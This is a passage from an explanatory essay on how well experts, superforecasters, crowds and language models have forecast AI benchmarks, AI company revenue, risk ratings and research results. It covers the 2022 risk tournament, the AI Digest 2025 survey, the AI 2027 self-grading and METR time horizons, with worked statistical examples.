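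The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Energy specialists do not always overestimate progress, however. Meng and colleagues checked specialists' earlier cost forecasts against 2019 prices and found that they had mostly underestimated progress.

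### Overall accuracy and the simple rules

Domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations of participants' scores. That is roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and it was not statistically significant.

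One group could still have been moderately more skilled, but the data make a very large advantage unlikely. With about 80 people on each side, chance differences in who took part could move the gap by about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, and luck in which questions resolved could move it further.

Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Some of this gap is probably due to a difference in effort, because participants had months to research and discuss their answers.

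Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasts. That would move an average forecaster to about the 84th percentile, and it is several times the gap between experts and superforecasters. This evidence suggests that, for someone who can afford a panel of ten, combining the forecasts matters more than which kind of forecaster they hire.

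Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast also failed to beat the trend rule. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but the institute calls the evidence weak. The experts in Tetlock's earlier research had also done worse than simple extrapolation. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), they struggled to outperform specialists from other fields even on questions in their own.

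The questions favoured these rules because many asked about unlikely events that did not happen, or about slow-changing quantities that kept to their trends. Suppose ten unrelated events each have a 5% chance of happening. If none happens, a rule that always says 0% gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while a forecaster who correctly says 5% scores 0.0025. There is a 60% chance of that, so the rule will probably win, although the forecaster understands the situation better. If one event does happen, the rule's average score is 0.1 and the forecaster's is 0.0925. The better forecaster can be expected to come out ahead only over many more such questions.

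Simple rules also have no noise. Taking the median removes much of the noise in people's forecasts, which is probably why it helped so much here. Averaging also helped a lot in the Good Judgment data.

A forecast of no change would almost certainly have done worse than either group on the three AI benchmarks, but most of the 38 questions were about subjects that changed more slowly.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

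AI experts in the tournament gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave it 0.38%. Nobody can score these forecasts now. The people who were most accurate about 2025 were not mostly on one side, so their accuracy doesn't give us a reason to take either side more seriously.

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about each of the long-run risks, and none were statistically significant. This is partly because the domain experts and superforecasters were similarly accurate. Comparing two groups can't reveal a link between accuracy and risk estimates when their estimates differ eightfold but their accuracy hardly differs.

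Weak early evidence supported the superforecasters' lower estimates of AI risk. According to a comment under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the participants who did best under reciprocal scoring gave the lowest probabilities for AI risk. But people who share the majority's opinion can predict it more easily, and participants who were more accurate on the resolved questions did not tend to give lower probabilities.

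The sample is too small to rule out a modest link. With 169 people, a true correlation of zero could easily appear as anything between −0.15 and 0.15. The accuracy scores are also a noisy measure of skill, since anyone can be lucky on 38 questions, and noise shrinks correlations:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R}.$$

Here $R$ is the share of the variation in accuracy scores that comes from lasting skill. If $R$ is a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 will appear on average as 0.15, which a study of 169 people would detect only about half the time. The mix of questions weakens the test further, because a participant who forecast hydrogen prices very well counts as an accurate forecaster, even though this has little bearing on what she thinks about AI in 2100.

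A larger tournament with more AI questions might not help either, because people who disagree about 2100 may agree about the next three years. Karger and colleagues found that those most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. If both camps expect the same thing in 2025, the results from that year can't be evidence for one over the other.

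Karger and his co-authors suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. They also found that the worried participants overestimated how worried the others were. This fits their explanation, but on many subjects people tend to assume that others agree with them. Someone can also believe, without contradiction, that AI will progress at an ordinary pace for three years and become dangerous decades later.

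Before the tournament began, three of its designers, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, anticipated much of this difficulty. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), they warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such risks because feedback is slow and early indicators of distant outcomes are hard to find.

Some of the long-run forecasts are inconsistent, which makes them difficult to correlate with anything. In a survey after the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 15% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median for the same event by 2100 was 5%. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The superforecasters' medians also fell, from 3.8% by 2070 to 3% by 2100. If everyone had been consistent, the medians would have been too, so at least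 some people gave inconsistent answers, which they would presumably have changed if they had seen them side by side.

### Explaining the AI miss

One explanation is that superforecasters relied too much on how slowly AI had progressed in the past. Hadshar summarises the tournament teams' written arguments for expecting advanced AI later. The teams pointed out that earlier predictions of it had a poor record, and some thought that impressive recent results should not outweigh the longer history. A superforecaster who took part also recalled that many of the others suspected another round of hype.

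This history is a reasonable base rate for the arrival of human-level AI but a bad one for test scores, because systems often improved quickly on particular tests during the same decades in which human-level AI failed to arrive. If the superforecasters carried their scepticism about human-level AI over to questions about test scores, their mistake was choosing the wrong base rate, not starting from one.

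In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel survey of spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. The public's median was 2037. The panels contain different people, so these results are only loosely comparable with those from 2022, but they suggest that superforecasters have become less cautious about AI.

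The AI experts may also have known more. They gave each of the four AI outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, and following a field closely ought to help with questions about next year's models. But the climate experts knew their field too, and their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot of progress in whatever they study, and in AI this happened to be right.

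The way the tournament recruited experts could have had the same effect. People who think AI may soon become dangerous have more reason than most researchers to spend months on a tournament about extinction. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes this danger seriously. Also, only five to nine AI experts answered the questions that Hadshar examined. If the benchmark questions had similar numbers, replacing two or three people could have noticeably changed the result.

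The experts initially forecast much higher spending on the largest AI training run in 2030 than the superforecasters did. After the discussions, the experts lowered their forecasts, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly.

How strongly the four AI results favour the experts depends on how closely they are connected. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two groups' probabilities, which gives

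$$\frac{21.4}{9.3}\times\frac{25}{7.2}\times\frac{43.5}{20.1}\times\frac{8.6}{2.3}\approx 65.$$

Odds of 65 to 1 would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better than the superforecasters did. If all four results reflect a single surprise, the odds are closer to the average ratio, about 3 to 1. If the results have a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 1.6 independent results, which gives odds of roughly 5 to 1.

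The lower figures are more believable. MATH and the Olympiad both test mathematics, and all four results depended on general improvements in language models. The participants also stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the investment that followed probably raised scores on every AI benchmark in the tournament. An analysis for Open Philanthropy of an earlier AI tournament on Metaculus found that forecasters had no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress. The 2022 participants therefore more likely missed one large change than made a consistent error that could be corrected for.

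Odds of 3 or 5 to 1 are still a reason to give AI experts somewhat more weight on AI benchmarks, but not on other subjects, because the results on climate technology favored superforecasters.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, but only five AI experts answered, and the outcome depends on one man's judgement. The questions about labour force participation in rich countries and the share of software and information services in the US economy may be more useful. None of the four AI results tested whether either group could predict what happens once people use the systems.

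## One-year forecasts of AI benchmarks, risk levels and revenue

People who forecast AI benchmark scores in the 2022 tournament waited until 2024 or 2025 to learn how accurate they had been. In annual contests, forecasters get results sooner and can try again on similar questions.

### Steinhardt's contests on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, a test of video recognition and a test of how well image classifiers withstand deliberately misleading inputs. Between 60 and 70 people took part through the forecasting platform Hypermind. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, or about $20 per person per question.

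| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Misleading images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Hypermind's software limited how wide an interval people could enter, which may explain the miss on MMLU but probably not the one on MATH. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the MATH result of 50.3% would very likely have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit.

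The MATH record of 50.3% came from a model called Minerva, which its developers announced on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if they had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high and the forecasters would have looked quite good. But the release date doesn't fully explain the error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong track record, to forecast the MATH score in 2026, and Minerva's score four years earlier was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

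Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse, but nobody had recorded such researchers' predictions. In July 2022 he therefore published his own for the following June. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports results of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better than he did, and Hypermind's forecasters did worst. The MMLU result again fell far outside the Hypermind forecasters' range. Their median had been 72.5% when Steinhardt pointed out publicly that combining two existing methods should already give about 74%, and they had another month to respond.

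Steinhardt had based his low opinion of experts' forecasts on hallway conversations. He became more optimistic after seeing the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, who wrote down numbers and had a small incentive to get them right. He also notes that experts who volunteer forecasts may be better forecasters than those who don't.

Steinhardt could also check his reasoning, because he had published it. He had correctly expected larger and better-trained models to raise both scores, but had forgotten that they would also train on more data. The paper that set the MATH record also described a method that scored about ten points higher, but it didn't count because it used training data that the rules excluded. If it had counted, his forecast would probably have been too low instead of slightly too high.

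### The AI Digest survey for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a broader survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. After filtering the data, the organisers had 421 respondents, most of whom came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. *Predict 2025 AI capabilities by Sunday* (Jonas_, 2025) also advertised the survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, many of whose readers worry about AI risk.

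According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, 73% of respondents reported professional or academic experience in AI, but most of these had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The corresponding date in the AI Impacts survey that winter was 2042. The AI Digest results therefore describe a young group that expected unusually fast progress, not AI researchers in general.

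The table gives the median forecast for the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. Annualised revenue is December's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Question | Starting level shown | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software issues | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
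| Cybench: hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The combined forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was very close to the actual result, but this was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model in the middle of the survey and reported a score of 24%, when the previous record was 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. Pooling the two groups offset their errors, and a different mix of early and late respondents would have changed the combined forecast.

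### What respondents' reasons reveal about the misses

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. On Cybench, some cited the difficulty of the tasks but did not extrapolate from the trend in scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because a system that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The organisers had also given everyone an outdated starting score of 35%. Binksmith and his co-authors later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

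Respondents who expected very high scores on SWE-bench Verified pointed out that companies were competing on it and that benchmarks often saturate quickly once scores start to climb. Epoch AI finds these arguments reasonable and isn't sure why the score stopped near 81%. One clue is that all the models it had ever tested had together solved only 87% of the problems, slightly less than a single system would have had to solve to reach the median forecast.

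The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. Some of the error may come from people forecasting total revenue for 2025 instead of annualised revenue in December, though of the 33 who explained their answers, only two clearly did this and nine clearly had the annualised figure in mind. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the contest, writes on Planned Obsolescence that she misread the question, and her forecast of $17 billion happened to be close to the total for the year. She then realised that the misreading hadn't affected her forecast, because she had multiplied the starting figure by the growth she expected.

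That starting figure was wrong. The $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the combined figure was about $6.4 billion. The miss therefore has two parts:

$$\frac{30.4}{16}\approx\frac{6.4}{4.7}\times\frac{4.75}{3.4}\approx 1.36\times 1.40.$$

The first factor is the error in the starting figure, and the second is the ratio of actual growth (4.75-fold) to the growth implied by the median forecast (3.4-fold). Assuming respondents would have predicted the same growth from a correct starting figure, they would have forecast about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly half of the miss on a ratio scale. Epoch AI attributes more of the miss to the extraordinary growth, partly because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue only to double or triple.

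On public concern, the median forecast was that 2% of voters would put technology first, and the outcome was 0.6%. The forecast was less than 1.5 percentage points too high but more than three times the outcome. A politician may not care about the difference, but an organisation planning a campaign for those voters would care a great deal. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters picked a small round number. Some who forecast more than 5% expected job losses or fears about AI safety to attract far more attention.

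Cotra erred in the same direction as the group on revenue and concern. She notes that being too optimistic about benchmarks and too pessimistic about revenue is the opposite of the mistake people usually attribute to AI forecasters. Revenue is only a rough measure of usefulness, because it shows that customers paid but not how much time they saved or whether their work improved.

### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

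Respondents also forecast how OpenAI would rate its own models under its 2023 Preparedness Framework, which used the levels low, medium, high and critical. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would. Both ratings rose within months. They gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high.

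OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025 and dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so the question about persuasion has no answer. Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the question about biological and other weapons ambiguous as well, because the new framework treated those threats differently. Epoch AI later counted that question as a yes because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard.

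This decision changes the group's score considerably. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, the three median forecasts average

$$\frac{0.4^2+0.35^2+0.7^2}{3}\approx 0.26,$$

which is slightly worse than always saying 50%. Without the disputed question, the average is 0.14. Three questions are far too few to measure skill anyway, but the example shows how much a forecaster's record can depend on how organisers handle a question whose definition has changed.

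Many respondents argued, apparently correctly, that models would struggle to devise truly novel threats. But they misjudged another way a model could reach the high level, which was by helping someone with basic training create a known threat. Other forecasters made the same mistake about biology uplift.

### Reading the 80% intervals

Some respondents added 80% intervals, ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The table shows how many of these intervals contained the outcome.

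| Question | Intervals given | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

Calibration is measured over many forecasts with different outcomes, but all 146 intervals for SWE-bench Verified were forecasts of the same outcome. If everyone had given the same interval, the share containing the outcome would have been either 0% or 100%, even if they were perfectly calibrated. The shares therefore don't show that respondents were underconfident about SWE-bench Verified or overconfident about revenue. A share below 80% on one question mostly shows that the outcome surprised people.

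The average across the seven questions is about 77%, close to the target, which is encouraging because people's intervals are usually too narrow. But seven outcomes in one field in one year are not much evidence, and the 35% to 39% of respondents who gave intervals may have been more careful than the rest.

One person's seven intervals provide even less evidence about calibration. Even if she is perfectly calibrated and the questions are independent, she has about a 15% chance of capturing four or fewer of the seven outcomes. If she widened all her intervals after such a year, she might be correcting for bad luck. She needs several years of questions, or many questions that resolve sooner, to distinguish bad luck from poor calibration.

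Revenue grows by multiplication, so it makes more sense for a forecaster to allow for half or double her median than to add and subtract a fixed amount. Suppose her median is $16 billion. Allowing $8 billion on either side gives an interval of $8 billion to $24 billion, while halving and doubling gives $8 billion to $32 billion. The interval score is the interval's width plus a penalty, which for an 80% interval is ten times the distance by which it misses. If revenue turns out to be $30.4 billion, the first interval scores $16+10\times 6.4=80$ and the second scores 24, where lower is better. If both intervals contain the outcome, the wider one scores eight points worse, so there is a limit to how far she should widen it.

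### Short timelines, long timelines and the same accuracy

Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but they were no more accurate than the others. Their accuracy scores on the benchmark questions averaged −0.014, compared with 0.059 for respondents with later dates (higher is better). This difference is tiny, since individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI gives a p-value of 0.39, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time if the two groups were equally accurate.

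People who expected AI to match humans at every task relatively late forecast the benchmarks just as well as those who expected it sooner. This complicates the naive reading, described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026), that the group's success on benchmarks puts AI on track to reach that point in 2030, the group's median date. Forecasters can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what they mean for real work. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expects advanced AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. They differ largely over how well benchmarks measure progress towards it.

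### How the creators of AI 2027 graded themselves

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which companies automate AI research and progress accelerates sharply. It included numerical predictions for 2025. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that the numerical measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, at which a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. The project later put the pace at about 75%, which shortens that to 16 months.

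A small error in a forecast score can mean a large error in the forecast pace of progress. The scenario had AI agents reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% in late September, which *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) calls "remarkably close". But the best score had been about 70% in the spring, so the scenario implied a gain of about 15 points in five months, or three points a month. The actual gain of 12 points in six months was two thirds of that pace. AI Digest, which accepted only first attempts, put the record at 80.9% at the end of December. By that measure, progress was only about 40% as fast as forecast.

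The 65% figure is also an average of very different results. According to a reply from the scenario's side on the blog Second Thoughts, the grade for company finances was 80% because it combined revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, with company valuations. The grade for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, was only 17%. The graders had decided that their original estimate of uplift in early 2025 was too high, but they compared the 2026 value with the unrevised estimate. This made progress look slower than if they had corrected both values.

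The true uplift is unknown, so the graders used their best guess. The evidence they were considering still varied widely in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a study that found AI made programming 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, and a survey in which Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 times. A grader could justify very different scores for the scenario by choosing between these sources.

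The scenario's writers graded it themselves, which gave them a reason to be generous. However, their handling of uplift lowered their score, and they published a result showing that progress had been slower than they predicted. An outside grader would still be better, mainly because the grader has to choose which measures to include and how to weight them. The AI Digest survey had a similar problem. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, decided how questions resolved and chose the scoring method, so he stayed anonymous on the public leaderboard. The best of his colleagues who entered under their own names came 10th out of 413.

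### What a correct benchmark forecast is worth

The close forecast for RE-Bench is limited evidence of accuracy, because the outcome of 1.13 comes from a test of Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, might have scored higher, but nobody had evaluated them on the benchmark. Some respondents also forecast scores above 1.82, apparently the highest possible average.

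OSWorld's maintainers replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about 10% of the tasks depend on live websites. The respondents had forecast a score on the 2024 version, so we can't measure exactly how wrong they were from a score on the later version. Epoch AI first gave the outcome as 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%, which raised the median forecast's error from about 6 points to 12.6.

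Faulty benchmark questions also make forecasts harder to judge. Epoch AI doubted that they had held down scores on SWE-bench Verified, because analyses at the time estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems had errors. But if a sixth of the problems rejected correct solutions, even a perfect programmer would score only about 83%. A forecast of 88% would then have been too high, even if the forecaster was right about how quickly AI systems would improve at programming.

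Scores can also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI's 24% on FrontierMath came from its own evaluation, but Epoch AI measured at most 18.7% for the same model and used its own figures to resolve the question. Respondents who extended the trend from 24% started from a score that Epoch AI would not have accepted.

Even a reliable score may not measure what people want to know. RE-Bench consists of self-contained problems with quick feedback, whereas AI research often involves many people and millions of lines of code. A company that correctly forecast a score of 1.1 on RE-Bench would still not know how many researchers it needed. The forecast is most useful to someone whose plans depend on tasks like those in RE-Bench, such as a developer who wants to automate well-defined experiments.

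Difficulty for people is also a poor guide to difficulty for AI. In May 2025 an analyst at Epoch AI expected the best FrontierMath score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, but it reached only 40.7%. About three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, so a system that could handle graduate mathematics might have scored 75%. But those levels were based on difficulty for people, and AI systems didn't solve the problems in order of level, partly because they could sometimes guess an answer without a full proof.

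### Forecasts for 2026 and the time-horizon trend

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran another survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January and added a question about uplift. They have not published the group's results, but Cotra published her own forecasts that month. She expected combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December and gave an 80% chance that it would be below $300 billion. She also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the most important problem.

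She also forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, would report by the end of the year. The record in January was 4 hours 49 minutes. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the record would reach somewhat under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. She writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that by early March this already looked clearly too low. LEAP's much lower forecasts were for the 80% horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey in April.

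Cotra also predicted that AI would probably not be able to write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal in 2026. By the summer she thought this forecast had failed too, but when she tried to score it, she found the outcome more ambiguous than she had assumed.

A time horizon looks easier to score because it is a number, but it is a statistical estimate. METR gives an AI system tasks of known length, measured by how long they take skilled people, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If $p$ is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, METR's basic model is

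$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t.$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the system's ability, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side equals zero. The model assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for the AI by the same amount.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced $\log_2 t$ with a flexible curve whose slope could vary. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for the AI systems than one that takes a few minutes. Their model also predicted success better on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, on all twelve proper scoring measures they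 used, though some of the differences could be due to chance.

Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially, and their estimates of the systems' underlying ability, after rescaling, almost exactly match METR's original horizons. METR's chart may thus be a good record of growing ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

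This matters most for forecasts beyond the range of the current tasks, the longest of which take people about 30 hours. Cotra pointed out in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon accurately. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate on longer tasks. If the new tasks include another range of lengths over which difficulty barely rises, the horizon could jump from days to weeks after a modest improvement in ability. If difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could stall while systems continue to improve. Someone who extends the trend to 2027 is therefore also forecasting which tasks METR will choose and how hard AI systems will find them.

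## Researchers and AI systems predicting research results and events

Researchers make a forecast whenever they decide an experiment is worth running. They usually find out quickly whether they were right, but the studies that checked such predictions found less skill than that feedback would suggest.

### Academics predicting an experiment on effort

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) describes an experiment in which nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. The instructions had 18 versions. Some offered money, such as 10 cents per 100 points, and others used charity donations or comparisons with other workers. 208 academics, mainly economists and psychologists, learned the average score under three versions and predicted it for the other 15.

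The mean of the academics' forecasts was off by 94 points per version, about 5% of the workers' average score. Individual academics were off by 169 points on average, and 96% of them did worse than the mean forecast. Averaging five academics' forecasts cut the error to 114 points.

Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Citations, field and having published on a treatment's topic weren't associated with higher accuracy either. The academics had expected highly cited colleagues to do better.

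Undergraduates, MBA students and online workers made larger errors than the academics but ranked the treatments just as well. Individuals in all these groups averaged about 0.4 on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 on average and a perfect one scores 1. The online workers' combined forecast scored 0.95, while the academics' combined forecast scored 0.83.

DellaVigna and Pope explain this with a simple model. Person $i$'s forecast for version $j$ is

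$$f_{ij}=y_j+a_j+b_i+e_{ij},$$

where $y_j$ is the true result, $a_j$ is an error that everyone shares on that version, $b_i$ is the person's tendency to guess too high or too low throughout, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The term $b_i$ adds the same amount to all 15 forecasts, so it raises the error without changing the ranking. The model divides forecasters into a better type, whose guesses are about 25 points too low on average, and a worse type, whose guesses are about 193 points too low and more than twice as noisy. About 89% of the academics belong to the better type, but only 32% of the online workers do.

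Academic training therefore seems to have helped people judge the overall level of effort. A manager who only wanted to know which incentive works best could have asked a crowd of online workers instead. But the survey was designed to take 15 minutes, and experts might gain more from their knowledge with more time.

### Neuroscientists against language models

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) compared neuroscientists with language models on a test called BrainBench. Each question paired an abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a version altered to give a different result, and participants had to pick the real one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, and the language models averaged 81.4%. Counting only answers from people in the top 20% of self-rated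 expertise on the question raised the neuroscientists' average to 66.2%.

The models didn't answer a question in words. Luo and colleagues calculated how surprising each model found each version, a quantity called perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right).$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th word or word fragment, given the text before it, and $N$ is the length of the text. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

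Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts in this test, which could have raised their scores. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have had an earlier draft online. Their accuracy fell a lot when they saw only the altered sentences, so they must also have used the background and methods, as well as any odd wording in those sentences.

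It is less clear what kind of knowledge these predictions rely on. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also do very well on BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners. The patterns could be about the brain, or about which results neuroscientists tend to publish when they use certain methods. Either kind would help a model predict the next abstract, but only patterns about the brain would help much with an experiment unlike earlier ones.

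### Choosing the better of two AI research ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) consider BrainBench too easy because even a small fine-tuned model scores above 80% on it. They gave people and models descriptions of two competing ideas, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Each pair of ideas came from a published paper that had compared them under the same conditions.

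Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Five researchers judged each pair, on a topic they knew. Their majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), while random guessing would average 50%. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a paper search was right on 29 (64.4%). Even counting only the answers of the researcher who scored best on each topic would have given 27.

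These 45 pairs are too few to conclude much about the gap. If the researchers and the system were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, they would still differ by seven or more pairs about one time in six. The researchers' true accuracy could also be as high as 60%. The evidence that the system has some skill is much stronger, since it got 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs right. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, it got 21 right, a score that random guessing would equal or beat about 8% of the time.

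GPT-4.1 scored only 51.9% before the extra training, and other models without it scored similarly. Wen and colleagues describe this as chance, but they counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it twice, once with the ideas in each order. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, so a score near 50% may reflect a little skill.

The large gain from training fits the idea that judgement improves with feedback. The system was trained on the outcomes of 6,000 comparisons, while the researchers got no practice on pairs with known outcomes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that cheaper models trained on past comparisons match or beat leading general models. Researchers might also improve if they practised on a few hundred such pairs, but no one has tested this.

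### A study in which people did better

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested people and GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI. Both received the same background material from before each advance. People correctly answered 73.0% of yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen by a given date, and GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly. On multiple-choice questions about which method would work, people got 67.0% right and GPT-4o got 40.0%, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

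| Study | Task | Chance | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DellaVigna and Pope | Rank 15 treatments | 0 (rank correlation) | About 0.4 individually; 0.83 for 208 academics combined | Not tested |
| Luo and colleagues | Pick the real abstract | 50% | 63.4% | 81.4% |
| Wen and colleagues | Pick the better AI idea | 50% | 48.9% | 64.4%, after special training |
| Wu and colleagues | Will this AI advance happen? | 50% | 73.0% | 52.5% (GPT-4o) |

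Leaked answers may explain part of the conflict. Wu and colleagues recruited people after many of the events had already happened and told them to skip any they recognised. Someone who has forgotten a paper may still know roughly what AI systems could do by 2026. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so it didn't include that information. But leaks alone could raise people's accuracy from 50% to 73% only if they knew the answers to 46% of the questions. If their accuracy without leaks was 60%, knowing about a third of the answers would be enough.

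GPT-4o was also an old model by May 2026 and, unlike Wen's system, had no special training for the task. But newer models didn't do better on the yes-or-no questions in the full collection, where GPT-5.4 scored 49.1%. Nobody has compared people with these newer models on the same questions.

The questions may also have favoured people. To create questions with the answer "no", Wu and colleagues changed a real result, for example by raising a threshold or adding a condition, and people may simply be quicker to suspect a strangely specific condition. One paper found that interactions between metal atoms dominate the effects of the material supporting them. The altered question asked whether a method would show this for particles smaller than 2 nanometres. The answer in the key is "no" because the abstract doesn't mention that size, but this doesn't prove the claim false. Even with unrestricted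 web search, GPT-5.4 got only 59.9% of the yes-or-no questions right, so many of the answers must be hard to establish even in hindsight.

The models also tended to expect advances too late. GPT-4o's median error was 26 months. When one question was written in April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. A system reached that score in May, earlier than any of them had predicted. Many human forecasters have made the same mistake about AI benchmarks.

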